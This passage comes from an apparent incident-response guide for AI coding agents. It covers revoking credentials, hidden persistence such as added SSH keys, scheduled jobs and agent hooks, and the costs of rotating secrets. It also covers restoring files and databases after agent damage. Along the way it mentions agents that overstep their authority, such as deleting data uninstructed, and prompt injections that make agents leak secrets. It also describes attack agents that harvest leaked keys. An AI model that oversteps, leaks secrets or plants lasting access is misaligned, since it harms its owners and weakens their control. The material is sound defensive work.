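The owner has to cancel a credential at the service that accepts it, and even that may leave some access open.

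| Credential | How to revoke it | What may remain open | How to close that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static key | Deactivate or delete it at the service | Sessions that someone obtained with it | End or block those sessions separately |
| Cloud role session | Deny the role's permissions to existing sessions | New sessions, if the thief can still assume the role | Disable the credential that starts them |
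| OAuth token | Revoke the refresh token or the application's grant | An access token already issued | Revoke it too, or wait for it to expire |
| Self-contained token | Add it to a list that every service checks | The token itself, at any service without such a list | Replace the issuer's signing key, or wait |
| SSH key | Remove the public key from every server and account | Connections already open | End them on the server |
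| Browser session | Use the account's option to sign out everywhere | Connected applications and separate app passwords | Remove them in the account settings |

A self-contained token contains its permissions and expiry time, signed by the issuer. A service can check the signature without contacting the issuer, so it may keep accepting a token that the issuer has cancelled. Replacing the signing key blocks the token once every service stops trusting the old key, but it also invalidates all other users' tokens.

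Revoking an OAuth refresh token prevents renewal, but if the current access token is self-contained, as many are, it may keep working for up to an hour or whatever lifetime the issuer chose. The IETF's standard for OAuth revocation recommends, but does not require, that revoking a refresh token also revoke the access tokens that came from it.

Revoking SSH certificates requires a revocation list on each server. Changing a password closes other browser sessions at only some services, so the owner should also use the sign-out option.

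### Amazon sessions that outlive a key

Deleting a key may not be enough to cut off access to Amazon's cloud. *Securing AWS Temporary Tokens*, a post by the security company Netskope, explains that nobody can list, delete or deactivate temporary credentials directly. If someone has used a permanent key to start a role session, deactivating the key leaves the session running. The owner has to remove the session's permissions instead.

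AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes how to revoke a role's temporary credentials with a policy called `AWSRevokeOlderSessions`. The policy denies all permissions to sessions that began before the revocation. This affects everyone using the role, so legitimate programs must start new sessions. The policy doesn't block new sessions, so a thief who still has the permanent key can start one too.

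For this reason, the developer has to deactivate the key before attaching the policy. Suppose a script on the example laptop uses the cloud key at 14:10 to start a 12-hour role session. The developer deactivates the key at 14:30, but the session would continue until 02:10 the next morning. Attaching the policy at 14:32 blocks it. If the developer had taken these steps in the reverse order, the script could have started a new session between them, and neither step would have blocked it.

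Other kinds of session need different treatment:

- **Session tokens for a user with a permanent key.** The owner attaches the denial to the user, since there is no role to attach it to.
- **Sessions through IAM Identity Center, Amazon's central login service.** Customers can't edit the roles it creates. According to AWS's *Use a Deny policy to revoke active user permissions*, they can block a user with a policy for the whole organisation. The steps in AWS's *Revoke active IAM role sessions created by permission sets* assume that this policy already exists. Ending the user's session in the login portal is a separate step.
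- **Temporary credentials created by the root user, the account's owner.** AWS states that nobody can change their permissions, so they have to expire. AWS recommends not creating them.

The developer also needs a separate login that can change the role's policies. Without one, a developer whose only administrator access was the stolen key may have to wait for help. According to Netskope's post, permanent key IDs start with "AKIA" and temporary ones with "ASIA", so the responder can tell which kind appears in a transcript or log. The log entry for an action taken with a temporary credential doesn't show who created the credential, so the responder has to find the separate entry for its creation.

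### Where new access may hide

An agent can create lasting access for an innocent reason, for example by adding a key so that a script can download code. Anyone who gets a copy of the key can still use it. The owner should check each service's own list of keys and users, starting from when the agent first had access, which may be long before anyone noticed a problem.

- **SSH keys:** the `authorized_keys` files on servers, and the keys in accounts at GitHub and similar services. One added line can let someone back in after the owner removes the original key.
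- **Scheduled jobs:** cron and systemd timers on Linux, launchd on macOS, Task Scheduler on Windows, and timers in cloud accounts. A job may not run until days later.
- **Deploy keys:** SSH keys that belong to a single repository. On GitHub, they keep working after the person who added them has lost access.
- **OAuth grants:** applications connected to mail, code or storage accounts. The owner should also look for mail-forwarding rules.
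- **New accounts:** cloud users, database users, invited collaborators and extra permanent keys, as well as changes to the trust policies of existing roles.
- **Changed agent settings:** permission rules, MCP servers, saved instructions, and hooks, which are commands that run automatically during a session. The next session could repeat the incident because of them.
- **Code already pushed:** build instructions, installation scripts and new dependencies. A build server might run them with its own deployment key after the owner has revoked every credential on the laptop.

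The last two are easy to miss because neither looks like a credential. Comparing the files with a version from before the session shows what changed.

Nelson and colleagues recommend searching other possible targets as well as the systems already known to be affected. They warn that the incident may continue elsewhere indefinitely if responders skip this search or do it superficially. In the laptop example, the developer would check the production server even if the transcript mentioned only the cloud key, because the agent could also read the SSH key.

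### Whether reading a secret counts as a leak

When an agent opens an .env file, its passwords enter the model's context, the text from which the model works. Whether they have then leaked is disputed. The text can end up in several places:

- **The provider's servers.** Unless the model runs locally, its provider usually receives the text again with each later request in the session.
- **Transcripts.** These may also end up in backups and exported logs.
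- **Memory files.** In a letter to NIST, Anthropic (2026) describes agents that routinely save preferences and summaries of documents for later use. Such a summary could include a password.
- **Other agents and tools.** An agent may pass the text to a sub-agent that uses another company's model, or include it in a request to an outside tool. Either would raise the exposure level to "sent".

One argument for treating the password as compromised is that the owner can't inspect or delete all these copies. The agent might find it in a transcript during a later session, and a prompt injection could then make the agent send it to an attacker. An intruder in the provider's systems might also find it. The owner also has only incomplete logs as evidence that the password went no further.

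There are also reasons not to replace every secret an agent reads. A company that uses a hosted coding agent already trusts the provider with its source code, and no unauthorised person is known to have the secret. A thief who can read both the .env file and a transcript on the same disk gains little from the transcript. Agents open configuration files often, so replacing secrets after every read would cause repeated outages, and staff might stop reporting the reads.

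The risk depends largely on whether the owner trusts the provider with secrets and can control the remaining copies. A company whose contract forbids the provider from keeping its data has less reason to worry than someone whose account lets the provider train models on conversations.

A reasonable compromise is to treat the secret as exposed but not stolen. The owner saves the evidence, removes the extra copies, and plans a replacement. It is better to replace the secret the same day if it has broad permissions and no expiry date, or if the agent read untrusted web pages while it had open network access. A token that expires within the hour may need no action if the agent couldn't renew it.

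### Official guidance

Nelson and colleagues' guide, SP 800-61 revision 3, has no step-by-step procedure because, they explain, the details now change too often and differ too much between organisations for one publication to keep up. Instead, they group the work into broad functions, including Respond and Recover. Containment covers stopping the agent and cutting its network connection, eradication covers disabling breached accounts and removing hidden access, and recovery covers changing passwords. Leaving every credential until recovery would give a thief extra time, but the guide allows recovery to begin during the response.

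The guide's definition of an incident fits agents less well. It covers events that endanger information or systems "without lawful authority". In its letter, Anthropic says that an agent using permissions its user granted arguably has that authority, even if it does something the user never intended. For example, an agent might delete every message in two sets of e-mails when the user meant only the messages in both. Anthropic adds that all seven examples in the guide involve an attacker. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026), a summary of more than 80 submissions to NIST, reports that Microsoft raised the same problem. But the definition also includes violations of security and acceptable-use policies, so a company can cover many such cases by writing a policy for its agents.

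NIST is considering changes. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a workshop in May 2026, proposed separate work on attacks against AI systems and on harm from their misuse or malfunction. An agent that follows a prompt injection and one that oversteps by itself would fall under different headings, but their owners would need to take much the same first steps.

In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which deals specifically with agents that act without authorisation. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though the agencies say the practices may also apply to those that deploy them. The guidance defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies or controls. The PocketOS deletion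 would probably qualify, but the theft of METR's key would not, because an intruder told the agent to reveal the key. The definition also excludes actions that result from prompt injection.

The October list puts collecting evidence before shutting down the activity, but the order need not be strict because the agencies advise using all the practices throughout an incident. On a workstation, stopping the agent first makes more sense because the transcript remains afterwards. The agencies also recommend verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume work. An owner can do this by removing the access that made the incident possible and testing the new limits.

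In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the guidance leaves victims exposed. One of the ten practices is coordinating with affected parties, but the guidance is mainly for the organisation running the agent. A victim such as Hugging Face has to contain an intrusion by agents it can't stop.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published in May by agencies from five countries, recommends that organisations test their procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from the compromise of an agent. It also recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. It does not give containment steps or an order for them. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert dated 30 November, concerns agents that attackers use,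 not an organisation's own.

Neither SP 800-61 revision 3 nor the five-country guidance explains which sessions survive the deletion of a key, or whether a secret in a model's context has leaked. Owners have to answer both questions for their own services and contracts. In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, recommends preparing a short-term containment plan for every AI system before deployment, because finding the cause of an incident can take weeks. For a workstation, the plan could fit on one sheet listing each service's revocation page and emergency contact. The owner should keep a copy off the laptop.

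## What secret rotation costs and when to do it

After containing an incident, the owner has a list of credentials that the agent read or might have read. Rotating a credential takes more work than revoking it, so the owner has to decide which rotations are worthwhile and which to do first.

### Rotating a shared password

The production database password on the example laptop is awkward to replace because the shop, the billing service and the reporting service all use it. The developer would go through six steps:

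1. Find every program that uses the password.
2. Create a new password.
3. Let the database accept both for a while.
4. Move each program to the new one.
5. Revoke the old one.
6. Check for failures.

Searching the code for the password finds only some of the programs that use it. GitGuardian lists other places where credentials end up, including build systems, container images and the systems of outside vendors. In its Shai-Hulud data, each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. The database's login records are a useful second source because they can include programs that nobody remembers.

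The developer should create the new password on a clean machine and store it where the agent can't read it. If it goes back into the project's .env file, the next session could expose it too.

Many databases allow only one password per user. To keep the old and new passwords working at the same time, the developer can create a second database user with the same permissions. If the developer misses a permission, it may break a feature that customers rarely use, such as refunds, so the mistake can go unnoticed for days. A thief can also keep using the old password while both work. If someone outside the company may already have the old password, the developer should revoke it before switching to the new one and accept an outage.

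Moving a service to a new password usually means changing a setting and restarting the service, since many programs read their passwords only when they start. If the password is part of a container image, the developer has to build a new image, and returning to an older version of the shop later would bring back the old password.

Revoking the old password may not close connections that are already open. A service that still has the old password can keep working until it restarts, perhaps weeks later. Closing the old connections straight away makes that service fail while the developer is watching, and also disconnects anyone who connected with a stolen password.

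Finally, the developer tries to log in with the old password, which should fail, and then runs the rarely used jobs by hand. A changed setting alone doesn't prove the rotation is complete. After an incident in January 2023, CircleCI, which builds and tests software for other companies, added a "last updated" time to some stored secrets so that customers could check their progress. That time shows when someone replaced the stored copy, but the service it unlocks might still accept the old secret.

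### Unknown services and forgotten credentials

Suppose the developer doesn't know that the finance department has a program that prepares invoices on the first of each month. The developer watches the database's login records from the 8th to the 15th, sees only the three known services and revokes the old password. Every check succeeds. The invoices fail on the first of the next month, and whoever investigates may not think of a password that changed two weeks earlier.

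Watching for a whole month would have revealed the program, but it would also have given a thief another month of access. As a compromise, the developer can block the old database user without deleting it, then restore access within minutes if something important fails. Ideally, the developer would restore access only from the failed program's address, because otherwise anyone with stolen credentials could log in again too.

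Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, made the opposite mistake by leaving credentials in place because it thought nobody used them. In October 2023 an intruder broke into Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses, and obtained thousands of Cloudflare's credentials. Cloudflare meant to rotate them all but missed one token and three service accounts, which are accounts for programs, according to *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas. In November the intruder used some of the missed credentials to enter Cloudflare's internal wiki, bug database and source code system. Through an account with administrator rights in the bug database, the intruder also created a new user as a second way in.

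An unused credential is the easiest to revoke, because no programs need to be switched to a new one. If the owner is wrong and something still uses it, the resulting failure will reveal who was using it. The percentage of credentials replaced is a poor measure of a rotation. Cloudflare missed only four out of thousands, and an attacker used those to get in.

### How long large rotations have taken

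Cloudflare removed the intruder on 24 November 2023. Three days later it moved much of its technical staff to a project called "Code Red", which replaced every production credential, more than 5,000 in all. Cloudflare already believed the intruder's access had been limited, and later confirmed this. But the intruder had read internal documents about the company's network, and Cloudflare worried that its logs might be incomplete.

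Code Red ended on 5 January, 39 days after it began. Prince and colleagues don't give a separate time or cost for replacing the credentials, and the staff also examined 4,893 systems and reinstalled every machine in the global network. The intruder had opened tickets about secret rotation and about Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach, so it is safer to keep the list of credentials still to replace somewhere the intruder can't read.

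CircleCI's incident began on a workstation, though the cause was malware, not an AI agent. In December 2022 the malware stole a session cookie from the laptop of an engineer whose job included creating access tokens for production systems. With it, the intruder could create them too, and on 22 December copied customers' keys, tokens and environment variables. On 4 January, 13 days later, CircleCI asked every customer to immediately replace all the secrets they had stored with it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *CircleCI’s unnoticed holiday security breach* (2023) reproduces the e-mail.

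CircleCI rotated some tokens for its customers. Rotating the tokens for Bitbucket, a code-hosting service, took less than four hours. Rotating those for GitHub took just over a week, even though CircleCI worked with GitHub to raise the limit on automated requests. CircleCI doesn't say how many tokens of each kind there were, but evidently a provider's request limit can determine how long a large rotation takes.

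One customer was the UK's Ministry of Justice, which used CircleCI to install software on a shared platform. The ministry's *Incident on 2023-01-05* (2023) explains that different applications on the platform shared service accounts, so the theft exposed more than staff had first expected. They decided to replace every secret on the platform in phases, starting with the accounts CircleCI used, then the Amazon keys those accounts might have exposed, and then the remaining Amazon keys. They then published instructions for the application teams to replace everything else. The work ended on 1 February, 41 days after the theft.

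| Rotation | Time from start to finish | What slowed or widened it |
|---|---|---|
| CircleCI, Bitbucket tokens | 3 hours 35 minutes | Not reported |
| CircleCI, GitHub tokens | 7 days 3.5 hours | GitHub's limit on requests |
| Ministry of Justice, all secrets on the platform | About 28 days | Accounts shared between applications |
| Cloudflare, more than 5,000 credentials | Up to 39 days | Inspection and reinstallation of machines in the same project |

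These are elapsed times. None of the three organisations published how many hours of work the rotation took or how many outages it caused, so these times are of little help in estimating the effort and disruption of replacing a single secret.

When CircleCI published its report, fewer than five customers had told it about unauthorised access to their other systems. That could mean that most of the rotations were unnecessary, that they worked, or that some customers hadn't noticed an intrusion.

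### How long leaked secrets stay valid

Most figures on secret rotation come from companies that sell products for finding or replacing secrets. GitGuardian, which sells both, tracks secrets it found on public GitHub in 2022 that worked at the time. Nearly 70% of them still worked in January 2025, and over 64% in January 2026. In January 2026 the share was higher for newer leaks, at 66% for those from 2023, 70% for 2024 and 77% for 2025. If the groups are comparable, most owners who replace a leaked secret do so within the first year.

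GitGuardian attributes the delay to fear of outages. Some owners may also have had little reason to act, because public GitHub has many abandoned projects and test accounts. The figures are therefore a better measure of neglect than of how quickly a company replaces an important key after an incident.

Verizon's annual study of security breaches, which combines data from many organisations, gave a much shorter time in 2025, with a median of 94 days to fix a secret leaked in a GitHub repository, as ASIS International's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) reported. The sample was small, at 141 cases. The two results are compatible if Verizon counted only the secrets that somebody eventually fixed.

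Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that it took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions in suppliers' cloud accounts. It also found credential abuse at some stage in 39% of breaches.

### How quickly attackers use them

In November 2026, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* described attackers who used ARTEX, a framework for AI agents that probe systems for weaknesses. The agents searched GitHub for the secrets that applications use to log in, then used those secrets inside the organisations that owned the applications.

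Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026), an article sponsored by GitGuardian, describes an attack in which an AI agent was taking data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's storage service for secrets, five minutes after starting its search. When some of its requests failed because they used the wrong version of the interface, the agent corrected them in about 28 seconds without human help. The article also cites an FBI alert about intrusions in which attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

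The five minutes began when the search started, and the secret may have been public for months by then. Other thieves wait before using what they stole. Cloudflare's intruder began testing the Okta credentials on 14 November, 27 days after the breach at Okta, so a complete rotation within three weeks would have kept the intruder out.

Verizon found that among organisations named as victims by ransomware groups and with a known credential leak in the preceding year, half had a leak within 95 days before the attack. This doesn't establish that the attackers used the leaked credentials. Small organisations in the data had a median of seven leaks a year, so many would have had a recent one by chance.

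Once a secret is public, someone may misuse it immediately, so its owner should revoke it before arranging a replacement. If an agent has read a secret but apparently not sent it anywhere, the owner usually has time to rotate it carefully, or to consider whether rotating it is worthwhile.

### A rule for deciding

Rotating a secret is worth the cost when

p × L > C

Rotating a secret is worthwhile when p is at least the threshold C/L, where p is the chance that someone misuses the secret before it expires, L is the loss that the misuse would cause, and C is the cost of rotation, including the risk of an outage.

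All the figures in the following example are invented. Moving the shop, the billing service and the reporting service to a new database password takes four hours each, at $100 an hour. There is a 2% chance of an outage that costs $20,000. The cost of rotation is then

C = 3 × 4 × $100 + 2% × $20,000 = $1,600

If a thief with the password could cause a loss of $500,000, the developer should rotate it when the chance of misuse is higher than $1,600 / $500,000, which is 0.32%, or about 1 in 300.

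A key for the staging environment is different. With a possible loss of $1,000 and a rotation cost of $200, its threshold is 20%.

Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that the logs leave an 8% chance that the agent read each of these secrets, and that nobody else could have obtained them. The password's chance of misuse exceeds its threshold if more than 4% of such reads lead to misuse, since 8% × 4% is 0.32%. The staging key's chance of misuse is at most 8%, even if every read leads to misuse. That is below its 20% threshold, so the developer can leave it until the next planned replacement.

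### Estimating the chance of misuse

There seems to be no published figure for how often somebody misuses a secret after an agent reads it. Data on public leaks is a poor substitute, because far fewer people can see a model provider's records than a public repository. The developer can still use the rule by trying several values of p. If p could be anywhere between 1% and 10%, the database password needs rotation and the staging key doesn't. The developer needs a better estimate only when the threshold falls within the range.

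The result also depends on how long the secret will remain valid. A 0.1% monthly chance of misuse adds up to 0.30% after three months and 0.40% after four, so the database password crosses its threshold in the fourth month. Waiting is reasonable if the company will replace the password in two months anyway, but a mistake if the password has no expiry date and nobody plans to replace it.

The rule also treats a 1% chance of losing $500,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of $5,000. A small company that a $500,000 loss would bankrupt should rotate at a lower chance of misuse than the rule implies. L should include only losses that rotation can still prevent, so it should exclude the cost of customer records that a thief has already downloaded.

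### Linked secrets

Applying the rule to one secret at a time can give the wrong answer. The example laptop also holds an SSH key for the production server, and that server stores the database password. As in METR's case, a thief with the SSH key could log in to the server and read the new password.

The rule assumes that rotation removes the risk. When it removes only part of it, the comparison should be

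(p − q) × L > C

where q is the chance of misuse that remains afterwards. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a script copied both the password and the SSH key and that a thief will use them, and replacing the key would cost another $400. Replacing only the password leaves q close to 1%, so most of the $1,600 is wasted. Replacing both costs $2,000 and prevents an expected loss of 1% × $500,000, or $5,000. The developer should count the $500,000 only once, because both secrets lead to the same records.

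Replacing linked secrets together can also save work. If two secrets belong to the same service, the developer may need to restart and test it only once.

### Rotating everything

A company could instead replace every secret the agent might have reached, as Cloudflare and the Ministry of Justice did after their intrusions. This avoids unreliable estimates of p and covers thefts that don't appear in the logs. For a laptop with seven credentials, replacing them all may also take less time than debating whether to replace each one.

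The risks grow with the number of secrets. If each of 50 rotations has an independent 2% chance of causing an outage, the chance of at least one outage is about 64%. At 12 hours of work each, the 50 rotations take 600 hours. If the staff do them in random order, they will spend on average almost 300 hours on less important secrets before they reach the most dangerous one.

A company that decides to replace everything should therefore still rank its secrets. GitGuardian warns against ranking them only by whether an automatic test shows they work. By its count, no such test exists for 46% of critical secrets, and about 10% of working secrets could do little harm. GitGuardian sells a ranking tool, but its advice agrees with the rule, in which the possible loss matters as much as the chance of misuse.

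Sometimes the owner can find out exactly which secrets a thief took. After a later theft of customer-support records, Cloudflare searched the stolen data and found 104 of its own API tokens. A similar search of an agent's transcript can produce a first, incomplete list of exposed secrets.

### Automated rotation

A secrets manager is a service that stores secrets and gives them to the programs that need them. Some can also rotate a database password. The manager creates the new password, tests it and marks it as current. Programs fetch it the next time they connect, and the manager disables the old one after a period when both work.

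Automation greatly reduces the cost of each rotation. In the invented example, if it cut the work to 15 minutes, or $25, and the chance of an outage to 0.5%, C would fall from $1,600 to $125 and the threshold from 0.32% to 0.025%. Like a short lifetime, automatic rotation also limits the harm from thefts that nobody notices.

The savings come only after somebody has found every program that uses the password and changed each one to fetch it from the manager. The forgotten invoice program would still fail at the first automatic rotation. GitGuardian's chief executive, Eric Fourrier, concedes in The Hacker News that replacing secrets is still the hard part because real systems depend on them. GitGuardian says its customers fixed five times as many secrets in 2025 as in 2024, but doesn't say how much of the increase came from automation or from having more customers.

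Automating rotation also concentrates power in one system, because a program that can replace every password can usually also read them or lock everyone out. The ARTEX agent took its data from a secrets manager. Microsoft has described malware that requests the contents of Amazon's Secrets Manager in at least 16 regions and looks for login tokens to HashiCorp Vault, a similar product. CircleCI stored encrypted secrets for many companies, but an intruder got around the encryption by taking the keys from a running program.

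An agent with broad access to the secrets manager could fetch each new password as soon as it was created, so rotation would not shut it out. Each program should be able to read only its own secrets, and no agent should be able to change the manager's rules. Using a separate rotation account for each group of systems limits what a thief can do with a stolen account. An error in the manager can break many services at once, so it is safer to rotate one group at a time and stop at the first failure.

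Replacing permanent keys with temporary credentials leaves fewer keys to rotate after the next incident. After its four weeks of work, the Ministry of Justice planned to introduce a secrets manager and replace permanent Amazon keys with role sessions. CircleCI likewise advised its customers to use OIDC wherever possible.

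## Restoring files, code and databases

After revoking the exposed credentials, the owner can start repairing what the agent changed. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) distinguishes the agent's context from the state of the world. The owner can always return the context to an earlier point by deleting later messages, but can return the world to an earlier state only if someone saved that state and can still restore it. If an agent has deleted a database, cutting back its conversation doesn't restore the database, and it removes the record of the deletion from the agent's context.

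*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats recovery as choosing which safe state to reach and how to get there. The state just before the mistake isn't always the best choice, because restoring it can destroy work that people and programs did afterwards. The owner should copy the damaged state before repairing it, in case the repair makes things worse.

### Version control and file-system snapshots

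Git, the most common version control system, stores a project's history as saved versions called commits. The owner can compare the current files with the last commit from before the session and restore the damaged ones. Git usually keeps commits that no branch points to for some weeks, so the owner can often recover a deleted branch too. Git can't recover text that nobody added to it, and most projects exclude files such as .env from Git.

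Reverting a commit leaves the original in the history. If the agent committed a password, anyone with the repository can still read it there, and removing it means rewriting the history and discarding the old commits. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a test task in which this clean-up conflicts with another repair. Somebody has deleted several colleagues' branches from a repository that also contains leaked credentials. The lost work survives only in commits that no branch points to, and the clean-up discards such commits, so the work has to go back on a branch first.

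A file-system snapshot covers everything on a disk volume, including uncommitted work and files that Git ignores. ZFS, Btrfs and Apple's APFS can take one almost instantly because they copy no file data at first. When a program later changes a file, the system writes the new data elsewhere and keeps the old data for the snapshot.

A snapshot on the same disk as the files is lost if the disk fails, and an agent with administrator rights can delete it. Restoring the whole volume also discards everyone's work since the snapshot, so copying out individual files is usually better.

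### Checkpoints built into coding agents

Several coding agents save checkpoints from which the user can restore the conversation, the files or both. These cover less than a snapshot. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* says the feature tracks changes made through three of the agent's tools, Write, Edit and NotebookEdit. Anthropic's Claude Code documentation warns that rewinding can't undo changes made by shell commands. WorkBuddy's *Checkpointing (Beta)* describes the same limitation in CodeBuddy Code. Amazon's Kiro keeps its checkpoints in a hidden repository and deletes it when the session ends.

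| Agent | Files it can restore | Changes it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Those edited with its file-editing tools | Changes by shell commands |
| CodeBuddy Code | Those edited during the session | Changes by shell commands |
| Kiro's command-line agent | Those changed during the session in the working directory | Files elsewhere, and everything after the session ends |

Agents often delete and move files with shell commands, so these checkpoints miss some of the most damaging changes. If Claude Code deletes a file with `rm`, rewinding won't bring it back, though the text may be in the transcript if the agent read the file earlier. It is safer to commit the project and take a snapshot before starting the agent.

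### Rewinding the agent and its files together

AgentRewind, the system Zhuang and colleagues built, returns the agent's context and its project folder to the same moment. It works like this:

1. At each call to the model, the system saves the context and records the folder's files in a Git repository outside the folder.
2. When the agent decides that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier point and writes a note about what went wrong.
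3. The system restores the files and the context to that point and adds the note.
4. The agent continues from there. The system takes earlier results from its log, so it doesn't run the earlier commands again.

Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on 82 long engineering tasks, each with a hidden list of checks. A run failed if the agent got stuck on the same check five times in a row. They compared AgentRewind with an agent that simply continued, one that restarted from the beginning with notes on its failures, and one whose actions a second model reviewed for safety.

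| Method | Tasks completed, GPT-5.4 | Tasks completed, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Restart with notes | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continue with safety review | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

With the smaller model, the advantage over restarting was not statistically significant. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of tasks, AgentRewind raised the success rate less, from 78.7% to 83.1%. The researchers also took 50 failed runs and gave each a second chance from the same point. AgentRewind completed 30% of them, compared with 8% for an agent that could only continue.

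Removing parts of the system changed how many tasks GPT-5.4 completed. When the system rewound the context but not the files, the model completed only 43.9% of the tasks, fewer than with no rewinding, presumably because it found changes it no longer remembered making. A user who rewinds only the conversation in a coding agent may create the same mismatch. The model completed 65.9% when the system rewound the files but not the context, and 51.2% when it rewound both without the note.

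These tests measured whether agents finished their work, not whether harm was repaired. AgentRewind doesn't restore .env files or other secrets, and it can't undo network requests or changes in outside services. If the project folder is a Git repository, a rewind also doesn't undo the agent's changes to the repository's history.

The note can also cause trouble if it records something, such as passing tests, that is no longer true of the restored files. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps general lessons but treats observations from the abandoned attempt as history that the agent has to check again. The system also reviews the agent's progress on a schedule, because an agent may not notice that it is stuck. It improved average success by up to 6.57 percentage points over other methods.

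Cutting back the context also helps after a prompt injection. In each of ten trials, *ElephantAgent* (2026) returned an agent to its last checkpoint without the injected text, in a median of 1.8 seconds. The restored state doesn't include the files in the agent's workspace. If the injection came from one of those files, the owner also has to remove it, or the agent could read it again.

Research on this kind of repair is scarce. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) examined 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. Only 27 offered any way to roll back, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. None reported how often recovery from corrupted data succeeded or what resources it took. The share offering rollback is probably higher among working systems, because the 435 include surveys, benchmarks and older work on human memory, which could hardly offer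 it. However, the searches specifically targeted work on rollback, which may have raised the share. The paper describes its counts as estimates.

### Process checkpoints and forgotten actions

A process checkpoint saves a running program's memory and other internal state so it can resume from that moment. CRIU and DMTCP do this for ordinary programs, and DeltaBox restores both the processes and the files in an agent's sandbox. The restored program still has whatever passwords were in its memory, including any that the owner has since replaced.

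Restoring a checkpoint rolls back the program but not the outside services it has used. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that pays Bob $500 and then crashes. The software restores a checkpoint from before the payment, and the agent, which has no memory of paying, submits the payment again. Banks guard against this by requiring a unique reference with each payment and ignoring any repeats. Ordinary software sends the same reference when it retries, but the agent creates a new one, so the bank processes both payments and Bob gets $1,000.

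Zheng and colleagues reproduced the problem using simulated services and Claude Code running on the Qwen3-32B model. The agent repeated the action in all ten trials with a restored checkpoint and in none of the ten without one. A dishonest payee who controls a service the agent uses could cause the crash on purpose.

Rewinding an agent can restore a used approval in the same way. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data and the agent carries it out. If an employee then rewinds the agent to just after the approval, the agent has the approval's single-use token again and can try to use it to delete another customer's data. This worked in both attempts when the service checked only the token's signature. A service that kept a list of used tokens rejected the reused token.

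Users of 12 agent frameworks had reported related problems, including e-mails sent twice. Zheng and colleagues found no framework that ensures an outside action happens exactly once. They propose keeping a record of every irreversible action outside the agent. After a restore, a second model would compare each new request with the record. If the request meant the same as a recorded one, the agent would get the old result without repeating the action. If it differed, for example in the recipient, the system would block it until somebody explicitly started a new branch of work. They had not yet built this system, and the second model could misjudge a request. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) extended the idea with a machine-checked specification of correct resumption, tests of five frameworks and a repair.

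Before resuming a restored agent, an owner can use the full transcript and the services' logs to list by hand the actions it took on outside services since the checkpoint, then give the agent that list. For payments, the software around the agent could derive the payment reference from the invoice number, so that a second attempt sends the same reference.

### Database transactions and point-in-time recovery

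A database transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. Until the program commits the transaction, a `ROLLBACK` command can cancel it. Many agent tools commit each change immediately, so `ROLLBACK` can no longer undo the change by the time anyone sees the result.

Point-in-time recovery can restore a database even after a mistaken change is committed, if somebody set it up beforehand. The database makes a full copy at intervals and continuously saves a log of later changes. The owner restores the last full copy from before the mistake and replays the log up to just before the mistake.

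Suppose an agent deletes last month's orders from a shop's database at 14:03, and a developer notices at 14:45. Returning the live database to 14:02 would bring back the deleted orders but lose any placed since then. The developer can instead recover the 14:02 state on a second server and copy only the missing orders into the live database. This takes more care, because other records, such as stock levels, may have changed since then.

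Restoring a database can also make revoked credentials valid again. If the shop stores its customers' access keys in the database, a backup made before a key was revoked still lists that key as valid. Zheng and colleagues cite a similar report about HashiCorp Vault, in which a single-use token reappeared after a restore. The owner should therefore repeat any revocations made since the backup before reconnecting the database to the network.

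### Undoing a change without losing later work

Waghmare and Sufi tested how simple undo methods affect work added after the agent's change. For files, they used four small texts and three methods. A whole-file restore puts back the saved copy regardless of later changes. A guarded restore does so only if the file hasn't changed since the agent's edit. A three-way merge compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, then tries to remove only the agent's edit. "Deferred" in the table means the method left the file unchanged so that a person could decide what to do.

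| Later edit by somebody else | Whole-file restore | Guarded restore | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restored the file | Restored the file | Restored the file |
| In a separate paragraph | Erased the later edit | Deferred | Removed the agent's edit and kept the later one |
| On the same line | Erased the later edit | Deferred | Deferred |

All four texts gave the same results. In another scenario, which had no saved copy, the test setup withheld the agent's edit. The researchers also looked at 59 recorded cases in which an agent added text to a file. Fifteen met their conditions for saving a private copy first, and a simulation restored all 15 files exactly.

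The next tests used Git and SQLite, a small database system, with two sets of data for each case. Both sets gave the same result every time.

| Agent's action | Method of undoing it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Git commit | Move the branch back one commit | Restored |
| Git commit during a merge | Move the branch back one commit | Files and branch restored, merge markers lost |
| Git commit, then a colleague's commit | Move the branch back one commit | Colleague's commit removed from the branch, agent's commit still there |
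| Unstaging a fully staged file | Stage it again | Restored |
| Unstaging a partly staged file | Stage it again | Wrong version staged |
| New table | Delete the table | Restored |
| New table with automatic numbering | Delete the table | An empty internal table left behind |
| New table, then somebody else's row | Delete the table | The newer row erased |
| Changed row | `ROLLBACK` | No effect, because the tool had already committed |
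| Changed row | Write back the saved value if the row hasn't changed since | Restored |
| Changed row, then a change to another row | Same | Restored, with the later change kept |
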